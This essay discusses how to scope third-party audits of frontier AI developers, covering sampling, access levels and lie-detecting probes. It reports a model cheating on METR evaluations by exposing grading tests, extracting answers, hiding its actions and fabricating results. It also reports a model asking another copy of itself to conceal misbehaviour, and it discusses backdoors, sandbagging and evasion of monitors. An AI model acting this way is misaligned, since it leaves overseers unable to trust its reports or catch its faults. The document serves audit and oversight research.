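Brundage and colleagues' four abstraction errors make a good checklist for auditors, who can easily forget something when listing the ways a claim could be false. One error, configuration drift, concerns changes to a system after the audit. The other three come from setting the scope too narrowly at the start.

Portfolio blindness, or examining only the most visible or best-behaved system, can happen without bad faith. A company's best-known model is the easiest to reach and usually has the best documentation, so both sides naturally suggest it. Copies of the weights in a customer's own data centre are much easier to overlook. If Larkfield has shipped a copy of Model A to such a customer, Larkfield's filters and monitors may not be running there, and that one copy would be enough to disprove the claim about monitoring.

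Components can also be safe alone but dangerous together. Suppose a user asks a model, in three separate chats, for a program that lists the machines on a network, a program that tries common passwords, and help joining the two. Network administrators have good reasons to make each of these requests, so an auditor who scores one answer at a time will find nothing wrong. To catch the combined risk, the auditor needs long tasks that use tools and run across several chats. Conversely, a model with alarming skills may pose little risk behind strong controls, so auditing the model without them could overstate the product's risk.

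Groups of agents make this harder still. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents coordinated through an improvised message board. An agent tested alone would have had no other agents to coordinate with. Including groups of agents in the scope would help, but auditors don't yet know how to examine them well. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the investigators admitted to lacking good ways to oversee many agents working together.

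The third error is to assume that strong security around the public product means the stored weights are safe too. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier developers. If someone stole Model A's weights and ran them without filters, the model could help with cyberattacks and Larkfield's first claim would still be true, because the stolen copy is not "this product". That should worry Larkfield's customers, and the auditor should point it out at the first step, when the wording can still change.

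### One model or the whole company

The main argument for auditing the whole company is that all three errors depend on a boundary drawn inside it. If every model, site and process is in scope, a risky system can't be left out because of where the boundary was drawn. Company-wide audits can also cover internal use, which most outside work has missed. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* observes that third-party evaluations have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally.

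Findings about a company also tend to last longer than findings about a model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance, such as who may approve or stop a release. Conclusions about models go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's refusals, while governance changes slowly.

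The case for auditing one model rests partly on cost and speed. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that auditing a single system costs at most $600,000, while the next level of audit, which takes several months and looks at company practices more broadly, costs $1 million or more. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days, so a six-month audit could easily end after the developer has replaced the model it examined.

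A narrow audit can also give a clear answer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit at their lowest level could conclude, for example, that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A customer can understand this claim, and another tester can try to refute it. It is much harder to refute the claim that "the company manages its risks adequately". Auditors also can't learn from board minutes whether a model can write a working exploit. Gomez and colleagues agree that model audits give the most direct signal about dangerous capabilities.

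However, Gomez and colleagues also rate model audits as the most expensive and disruptive of the three kinds, because they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. They rate governance audits as the cheapest. They are writing about audit departments inside companies, but outside auditors need the same specialists. A single-model audit is therefore cheap mainly because it covers only one model, and a short review of who approved the release and what other models exist would probably add little to the cost. That review seems a better use of the last tenth of the budget than another round of tests.

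The better scope depends on the claim and on who will rely on it. A bank that wants to use Model A in its customer service mostly needs an audit of Model A. A regulator worried about what Larkfield's own agents might do inside the company needs an audit of the whole company, and an audit of Model A alone could falsely reassure it.

A middle option is to cover the whole company but ask only a few questions about it. GovAI recommends starting with at least three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, their permissions and security controls, and model alignment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three slightly different ones: what internal incidents reveal about alignment, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR had already taken a company-wide approach, which it called "entity-based",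 in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The two lists overlap on alignment and on keeping agents under control, but only METR's includes AI's effect on the pace of research, so even specialists in the same kind of risk don't agree on a minimum scope.

A developer can also commission several partial audits. OpenAI announced four in November 2026, which ITPro describes in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Together, these audits should reveal more than any one of them could. But all four are mainly about how models behave, and none of them, as ITPro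 describes them, covers the theft of weights or misuse by customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole when several organisations share an audit. Without a lead auditor, no one is responsible for identifying what all the audits omit.

### Which evaluations to use

Once the models are in scope, the auditor has to choose the evaluations. They can rerun the developer's tests, read the developer's results, or use private tests that the developer has never seen.

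Rerunning a test shows whether the developer carried it out as described and reported the result accurately. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors reproduce a sample of a company's internal evaluations, which they think could expose cherry-picking as well as sloppiness. But a rerun misses whatever the original test missed. If Larkfield's hacking tests contain only puzzles from student competitions, rerunning them can confirm that Model A is bad at those puzzles, but not that it is bad at hacking real systems.

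Reading results takes less work, but the auditor needs to see all of them. OpenAI says that it gives outside assessors "select evaluation results" to illustrate how a model's capabilities have improved. These are useful for planning tests but are weak evidence of safety. Suppose Model A is dangerous and Larkfield has ten different tests, each of which has an 80% chance of detecting the danger, independently of the others. If Larkfield ran only two of them, the chance that both would miss the danger is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If it ran all ten, it could show two clean results whenever at least two tests missed the danger. The chance of no misses is 0.8¹⁰, about 11%, and the chance of exactly one is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, about 27%, which leaves a 62% chance of at least two. The auditor would see two clean results in either case, but they are much weaker evidence of safety if Larkfield picked them from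 ten.

A complete set of scores can still mislead if the auditor can't see the runs behind them. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate how long a software task the model could handle, measured in human working time. The model often cheated, and the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that counting it as failure gave 11.3 hours, leaving those attempts out gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. An auditor who received only one of the numbers would not have known about the others. The scope should therefore include full transcripts, and the auditor should write down the scoring rules before seeing any results.

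Private tests avoid some of these problems because the developer can't train a model on questions it hasn't seen. That protection weakens if the developer keeps the questions afterwards. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, retain or train on an auditor's tests without consent. They also suggest hiding "canary" data in the tests so that auditors can detect whether a model was trained on them. The main drawbacks are that good private tests are expensive to write and that outsiders can't easily judge the quality of a test that has to stay secret.

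Experts can also devise their own tests. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to work through biology scenarios of their own with a helpful-only model and score how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. This can reveal dangers that no fixed test covers. But the specialists had to guess what a novice would find useful, which is difficult for people who know the subject well.

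None of these options fully addresses the concern that models behave differently when they notice a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one might expect them to behave better under observation. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, which suggests that such tests are more reliable for comparing models than for predicting how often a model will misbehave. OpenAI supplements these tests by observing models in training and deployment and by using AI agents to search for bad behaviour. For the same reason, an auditor of Model A should include records of real use in the audit's scope alongside the test results.

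An auditor of Model A with a limited budget could sensibly get the full list of Larkfield's tests with every result, rerun a few chosen at random, and spend the rest of the time on private tests. The reruns show how far the auditor can trust Larkfield's results, and the private tests cover what Larkfield didn't think of.

### Who picks the sample

A large developer may have too many models for anyone to examine them all. Suppose Larkfield now has 40 variants, counting checkpoints, customer versions and internal builds. Someone has switched off the monitoring on 4 of them, but the auditor doesn't know this and has time to examine only 10.

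If the auditor picks at random, the chance that the first variant is sound is 36 out of 40. If it is, 35 of the remaining 39 are sound, so the chance that the second is also sound is 35/39, and so on. The chance that all ten are sound is

(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × … × (27/31) ≈ 0.30

The auditor therefore has about a 70% chance of finding at least one faulty variant. In general, if N variants include K faulty ones and the auditor examines n, the chance of finding at least one is

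1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The table applies this formula to Larkfield's 40 variants.

| Variants examined | Chance of finding a fault if 4 are faulty | Chance if only 1 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.7% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| 15 | 86.2% | 37.5% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 50.0% |
| 21 | 95.8% | 52.5% |
| 38 | 100% | 95.0% |

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of four faulty variants, the auditor must examine 21 of the 40, slightly more than half. If only one variant is faulty, the auditor must examine 38 to have the same chance of catching it. A claim that begins "no model in this company" therefore takes a lot of work to check by sampling.

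These figures assume that the auditor always recognises a faulty variant. If the auditor recognises one only four times out of five, the chance of finding a fault in a random sample of ten falls from 70% to about 60%.

They also assume that the auditor chooses the ten variants. If Larkfield chooses, it can take all ten from the 36 sound variants, which would leave the auditor no chance of finding a fault. This could happen without dishonesty if Larkfield offers the variants with the best paperwork, since those are likely to be the ones with working monitors.

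How the ten variants are chosen affects how much a clean result should reassure anyone. A reader might initially think it equally likely that four variants are faulty and that none are. After a clean random sample of ten, the reader should lower the probability of faults from 50% to about 23%, because a clean sample was certain if there were no faults and had a 30% chance if there were four. If Larkfield picked the ten and would have avoided any faulty ones, a clean sample was certain either way, so the reader should stay at 50%.

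Random choice doesn't make up for an incomplete list. If Larkfield leaves all four faulty variants off it, the chance of finding one is again zero. If it leaves off two, the auditor draws ten from a list of 38 with two faulty variants, and the chance drops from 70% to 46%. So the auditor should spend some of the budget on checking the list before sampling from it. Brundage and colleagues suggest looking for computing power that the declared models don't explain, comparing public documents with private ones, and protecting employees who report omissions. The list should also cover every site, since a data centre that Larkfield never declared could hold models that appear nowhere else. Larkfield should hand over the list before it learns which variants the auditor will examine, so that it can't tidy up just those.

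The same reasoning applies to documents and people. Mother Jones reports that under the arrangements OpenAI announced in November, OpenAI will select the employees whom Apollo Research may interview, and Transluce can work only with models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The assessors will still see much more than the public does. ITPro reports that OpenAI may share source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things. The assessors may well find serious problems. But if they find none, nobody can use a calculation like the one above to estimate how likely they were to find a problem, because OpenAI helped choose what they examined.

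### Choosing by risk instead of at random

Random sampling treats all 40 variants alike, although an auditor usually has some idea which ones are worrying. Gomez and colleagues recommend planning audits around an organisation's risks instead of auditing each part in a fixed rotation. Maheshwari and colleagues say that reports on internal use can generally focus on the most capable or highest-risk internal model. At Larkfield, an auditor following this advice would start with the versions of Model C that can write to the company's network.

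How well this works depends on the auditor's judgement. Suppose the auditor marks 15 of the 40 variants as high-risk. Those 15 include three of the four faulty variants if the auditor's judgement is good, and none if it is bad. The table compares three ways of allocating the same ten examinations.

| How the auditor chooses ten variants | Chance of finding a fault if the judgement is good | Chance if it is bad |
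|---|---|---|
| All ten at random from the 40 | 70% | 70% |
| All ten at random from the 15 high-risk variants | 98% | 0% |
| Seven from the 15 high-risk variants, three from the other 25 | 89% | 42% |

The mixed approach protects against bad judgement but loses some of the benefit of good judgement. This seems worthwhile for most audits, because a field this young has little evidence about which warning signs matter. The incident at Hugging Face, for example, began in a test environment, which many people would have considered one of the safer places to run a model.

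OpenAI applies a similar idea in its own monitoring. A first screen that takes little computing power checks a model's internal activity for signs of trouble and passes suspicious cases on for closer review. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity the screen cleared, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Diario TI reports that the company is still working out whether the screen can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The random cases can help it find out what the screen misses.

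Choosing by risk also makes it harder to estimate how common faults are across all the variants. If an auditor finds faults in three of ten randomly chosen variants, the auditor can reasonably estimate that about 30% of all the variants are faulty, with a wide margin of error. If the ten were the most suspicious ones, the same finding is little help in estimating how many of the other thirty are faulty. The auditor should therefore report results from the random part of the sample separately.

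Finally, someone has to rate how risky each variant is. Larkfield knows its models best, so its opinion is valuable, but if its ratings decide which variants the auditor examines, Larkfield is again choosing the sample, though less obviously. The auditor can reduce this problem by basing the ratings on easily checked facts, such as which parts of the network a variant can reach, how much computing power it uses, and how recently its safeguards changed.

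## Deciding how much access the auditor needs

After the auditor and the developer agree which models are in scope, they have to decide how much of each model the auditor may see. Auditors usually ask for more access than developers offer, but no single level of access suits every audit. Bucknall and Trager reviewed past studies and interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), and found that the access researchers needed varied greatly with their subject. Auditors also need enough time and computing power, because an auditor with full access but only two days can't examine much.

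### What each depth of access allows

The shallowest useful access lets the auditor send a model text and read its replies. Charnock and colleagues also count several valuable extras as black-box access, because the auditor still sees only text. These are earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the option to switch off safety filters, and the model's raw reasoning, which is the text it writes before answering. The reasoning helps an auditor tell whether a model can't do a task, won't do it, or is pretending that it can't.

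Auditors can't test everything a user might type, so their queries can miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. If the trigger is four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences, and a million queries that each try one would cover one ten-billionth of them.

Token probabilities give the auditor more information per query. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every next token and then picking one. Suppose Larkfield's Model A would choose the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question once in a thousand attempts. An auditor who asks 100 times and reads only the answers has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing that choice. An auditor who can see the probabilities learns that rate from one query. Probabilities help less with long answers, because a model can word the same dangerous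 advice in many ways, each with a tiny probability.

Fine-tuning means training a copy of the model further on examples the auditor chooses. If a small amount of extra training lets a model pass hacking tasks it used to fail, the model probably already had the skill. Charnock and colleagues consider this test especially valuable when customers can also fine-tune the model, since a malicious customer could do the same.

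Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. An auditor can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them, such as those that accompany lying. Gradients show how a small change to any internal number would alter the output, so the auditor can search for hidden behaviour systematically instead of guessing at prompts. An auditor who holds the weights can do all of this independently, but the developer can also offer much of it through an interface that keeps the weights on its own servers.

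Even a model's weights don't record everything about how it was made, so Charnock and colleagues treat information about a model as a separate kind of access. A developer might name the topics it excluded from the training data, estimate how much hazardous material got past its filters, or let the auditor search the data under controls. It might also provide anything from a yes-or-no assurance about its own tests to full transcripts of them. An auditor could learn from such records that Model A had already been trained on the questions in a hacking test, which would make a good score meaningless.

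Deeper access also takes longer to use. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they have to rely on existing tests and can't repair the ones that break. When Charnock and colleagues published in January 2026, they knew of no developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

### Three levels of access to a model

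Charnock and colleagues combine these options into three access levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries to checkpoints and a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, filters on or off | Token probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines, the filters themselves |
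| Information | Outline of the training data, standing instructions, assertions about internal tests, how the filters work | Tool settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

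The authors think that companies could already offer AL2 with little risk to their security. AL3 was more speculative in January 2026, when they found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model. In November, OpenAI agreed to have Goodfire analyse models during training, which may make AL3 less speculative.

A contract that uses these levels should list the items each level covers rather than rely on the label. The paper describes AL1 as "minimal information", yet AL1 includes the design and measured performance of the safety filters, which the paper elsewhere classes as "substantial". A developer could agree to AL1 and honestly believe it had promised less.

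### Four levels of confidence in an audit

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| | Duration | Access (cumulative) | Can detect | Would probably miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, raw reasoning, token scores, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safeguards | Capabilities that need skilled prompting, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
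| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals of key systems, safety cases, computing records, interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, practice that departs from policy | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All internals of all models, training data, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
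| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes that the areas it samples are representative and that nobody is lying. The auditor tries to rule out deliberate deception only at the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

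An access level describes what a developer gives the people who test a model, while an assurance level describes how much an audit can establish, ultimately about the whole company. Even six weeks of AL3 access to Model A would therefore provide at most limited assurance about Larkfield if the audit left out Model C.

The two scales also divide access at different points. AAL-1 includes the scores a model gives each possible next token, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. AL1 to AL3 have no equivalent of the hardware checks and surprise inspections in AAL-4, because even full access to a model's internals doesn't protect an auditor if the developer has handed over the wrong model.

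### How much deeper access helps

Both scales assume that an auditor who sees more will find more. Goyal and colleagues measured how much more, and whether extra data or computing power could do the same job. They trained small neural networks as probes to play the part of auditors, then varied three resources:

- access, which started with the model's output and worked back through its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output;
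- data, the number of queries or transcripts;
- compute, which they measured by the size of the probe.

Each combination of resources was run 64 times. When two combinations performed equally well, an auditor could in principle trade one resource for another, for example by accepting less access to the model's internals in return for more queries.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap. For a model that approves loans, this would be the difference between the approval rates of two groups:

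gap = |approval rate of group 1 − approval rate of group 2|

The researchers trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers and gave the probes 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes cut it by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access by only 1 to 3.

This makes sense because the gap is a fact about the model's outputs. Suppose an auditor sends n queries, half for each group, and compares the approval rates. If both true rates are near 50%, the standard error of the estimated gap is

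√(0.25/(n/2) + 0.25/(n/2)) = 1/√n

The sampling error is 50 percentage points with 4 queries, 10 with 100 and 1 with 10,000. Access to the model's hidden layers does little to reduce the error from too small a sample.

The second task was to catch a dishonest developer. For example, the auditor asks about one loan applicant, and the developer reports the model's answer for another. The researchers trained 1,500 more classifiers and measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

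Probes that saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50 however much data or compute they had. Adding the raw score behind the answer raised this by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output then raised it by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, for an average of about 0.69. That average includes runs with very little data. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely did.

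How much access an auditor needs for this task depends on how well the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the simulated developer replaced the real input with a similar one that had the opposite answer but about which the model was similarly confident. In a cruder version, the developer simply picked the nearest input with the opposite answer. The model was barely sure about those inputs, so the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. A careful cheat could also try to fabricate the hidden layers, though Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder than changing a single answer.

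The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each model was asked whether simple factual statements were true, with instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probes received the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
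|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one hidden layer gave the probes most of the benefit of full access. It also helped slightly more than a large amount of extra data. Probes with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92, while those with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers scored 0.90. Compute mattered little. Making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did about as well as the best neural probes in almost every case.

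However, the averages of 0.90 and 0.92 combine very different results across models. On Qwen, probes with one hidden layer scored 0.98, while probes with more data scored 0.88. On Gemma, both scored 0.93. On Mistral, the probes with more data scored higher, 0.88 to 0.85. A regulator who set an access requirement after testing only Qwen would overestimate how much auditors of Mistral needed the hidden layers.

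The probes also did much worse on unfamiliar lies. With all the data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge of an answer to a user with harmful intentions. When models lied by picking a different option in a multiple-choice question, the probes did no better than chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). Training on more transcripts of the familiar lies made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse, on average, at detecting new ones. A plausible explanation is that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie.

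For most audits, 0.67 is the more relevant figure. An auditor who suspects that Model A is hiding its hacking skills is unlikely to have thousands of labelled examples of it hiding them, so would have to train a probe on some other kind of lie.

These results are better evidence about which resource matters for which task than about how well a real audit would do. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and three small hidden layers. The language models were open, and the lies came from a benchmark. The simulated auditors couldn't fine-tune a model, read its training records, interview staff or choose a question based on the previous answer. They also learned from cases where the researchers knew the truth, and real auditors often lack such cases. But a better method might get more out of the same access, so the scores are a minimum for what is achievable.

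The finding that compute matters little for detecting lies also applies only to the size of the probe. Testing a frontier model can take far more computing power. OpenAI says it used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to run automated searches for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. An outside auditor would need more than 1,000 of these chips running nonstop to match that in four weeks.

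Charnock and colleagues say that the different aspects of access don't appear to substitute for one another, although they accept that token probabilities can partly make up for a shortage of time. Goyal and colleagues found that substitution sometimes works. Both can be right if substitution depends on where the evidence is. More queries can replace access to internals when the outputs contain the evidence, as with fairness, but not when the outputs would look the same whether or not the claim was true, as with the manipulated yes-or-no answers. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

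### A real case: GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had fairly good access but no reliable way to score the results. Before the launch, OpenAI gave METR the model versions and raw reasoning mentioned earlier, a guide to setting up its Codex agent software, updated answers to a risk questionnaire, accounts of internal incidents, and scores from other benchmarks. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, this was black-box access to the model with useful extra information.

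METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon. As eWeek explains, this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. To estimate this, METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one case, it hid code in an intermediate submission to expose the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Sol then tried to hide what it had done. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledged in its documentation that Sol cheated and fabricated research results. The table gives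 METR's three estimates with their margins of error.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's skill, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which made the estimate extremely uncertain, with an upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

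Deeper access would probably not have solved this. Activations might have helped METR detect cheating, but METR would still have had to decide how to score it and would still have lacked results for long tasks. It needed tasks with fewer loopholes, more long tasks, and time to rerun them. METR also suspects that the wording of its instructions affects how often models cheat, which it could investigate with ordinary queries. Testers of a later model also ran short of difficult tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, which measures what a model can do without written reasoning, reports that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks. The testers had to add ten invented, longer benchmarks to get even a rough estimate.

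METR still reached the broad conclusion that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. But it based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so the conclusion was less independent than one based on a successful measurement would have been. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

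Deeper access matters much more for another question METR raised, which is whether future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from a company's monitors. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught these attempts, and said it could become more worried if a later model appeared to misbehave much less. It considers it impossible to check whether a model is hiding misbehaviour in a traditional evaluation before release, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

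OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may behave better, or it may be better at recognising a test. The percentages fit both explanations, so an auditor would need other evidence, such as Astra's reasoning during the test and records of its behaviour in real use.

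### Matching depth, time and compute to the claim

A reasonable rule is to give the auditor the shallowest access that would let them tell a true claim from a false one, and then enough time, queries and compute to make the remaining uncertainty too small to change the conclusion. The table applies this rule to some claims that Larkfield might make.

| Claim | Access needed | Best use of extra resources |
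|---|---|---|
| Model A treats two groups of loan applicants alike | Queries | More queries |
| Model A can't help an amateur hacker | Queries to a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, and fine-tuning if customers have it | Time to build and repair tests, compute for long tasks |
| Model A isn't hiding its skills | Raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning | More varied examples of concealment |
| Model A has no backdoor | Activations, gradients, training data | Specialists' time |
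| Larkfield removed hacking manuals from the training data | Training records and searches of the data | Time to check samples |
| No Larkfield model runs without monitoring | Logs, computing records and interviews across the company | Continuous checks |

The first half of the rule needs a test, because an auditor can easily be wrong about what a given depth of access will reveal. An auditor could adapt the method that Goyal and colleagues designed for researchers in controlled conditions. Before negotiating with Larkfield, the auditor could take an open model, have a colleague plant a backdoor or train it to underperform, and try to find the fault with only the access Larkfield is offering. If the auditor does no better than chance, more queries of the same kind won't help. The trial should include faults the auditor hasn't prepared for, because the lie detectors did badly on unfamiliar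 lies.

The auditor should decide in advance how much uncertainty is acceptable. Suppose Larkfield says that Model A goes beyond its instructions in fewer than 1% of tasks. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no violations in 100 independent trials would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a clean result would be weak evidence for the claim. With 300 trials, the chance falls to about 5%. If each trial takes an hour of computing and a person needs ten minutes to check the transcript, 300 trials would require 300 hours of computing and 50 hours of staff time. The auditor should add time for broken tests and for disputes over what counts as a violation.

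The acceptable uncertainty also depends on what happens if the auditor is wrong. A minor update to Model A may need only a quick check with queries, while a decision to give Model C control of Larkfield's network would justify months of work with full access to the model's internals.

The auditor can also use this to decide which compromises to accept. If Larkfield won't share activations, an auditor checking for fairness can accept more queries instead. But extra queries may not be enough to check whether Model A is hiding its skills. In that case, the auditor should make a narrower claim, such as that Model A showed no dangerous hacking ability in the tests, and say that the access was too limited to check for deliberate underperformance.

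## Reasons for refusing access and ways to protect what is shown

Larkfield may have a good reason for not sharing its activations. Most reasons developers give for refusing access contain some truth, but a developer can easily stretch a reason for withholding one item to cover many others. To test a reason, an auditor can ask what harm the access could do, which items could cause that harm, and whether a narrower measure would prevent it.

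### Trade secrets and stolen weights

A developer's most valuable trade secrets include its models' architecture (how the network is arranged) and its training methods. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods were 16 months behind could, by learning all of the developer's methods, match its model with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise need.

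This justifies keeping the full training recipe from anyone likely to reuse it, but not hiding how many models a company has or whether anyone monitors them. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (hired hackers) under controlled terms. AI evaluators are a harder case because there are few of them and they often work for several rivals. Reuters reports that developers fear embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for a period, could take secrets to competitors. In October 2026, the two sides were discussing whether lab employees should observe these evaluators at work, and whether to ban evaluators from working at two labs at once. The ban seems better because employees may speak less freely with a colleague watching, but it would further limit the supply of evaluators.

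Sometimes the same details in a document are both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Suppose Larkfield records in a memo that training Model C on 3,000 simulated break-ins raised its coding scores by a fifth. A rival could copy the method, but the same details help explain to an auditor why Model C is so good at hacking. If Larkfield blacks out the number and type of exercises, the auditor learns only that coding scores rose. To protect the secret without hiding the evidence, Larkfield has to control who reads the memo and what they may repeat.

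Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. The auditor would need to choose or test that system, because a summary that left out the break-ins would be no better than the redacted memo. Some overlaps are easier to resolve. An auditor needs to know which version of a model it tested. A detailed description could reveal technical secrets, but Bucknall and colleagues note that an arbitrary ID number would not.

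Theft of the weights is a more serious danger, because the developer could never recall a stolen copy. Hurel and colleagues report that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. This risk justifies refusing to hand over a copy of the weights, but not refusing to run an auditor's tests on the developer's own servers. Token probabilities are a borderline case, since attackers can use them to work out the width of a model's internal layers. Bucknall and colleagues think that legal agreements could plausibly deal with this, and that software might one day detect the pattern of queries such an attack requires.

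### Dangerous knowledge and personal data

A helpful-only model might tell an auditor, or someone who had stolen the auditor's password, how to make a weapon. A list of prompts that got past a model's filters would also help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. These dangers justify limiting helpful-only access to vetted specialists for a fixed period, and keeping working prompts out of public reports. They don't justify refusing this access to everyone, because then no outsider could measure how dangerous the model is. Hurel and colleagues suggest matching access to an evaluator's clearance, and requiring evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours.

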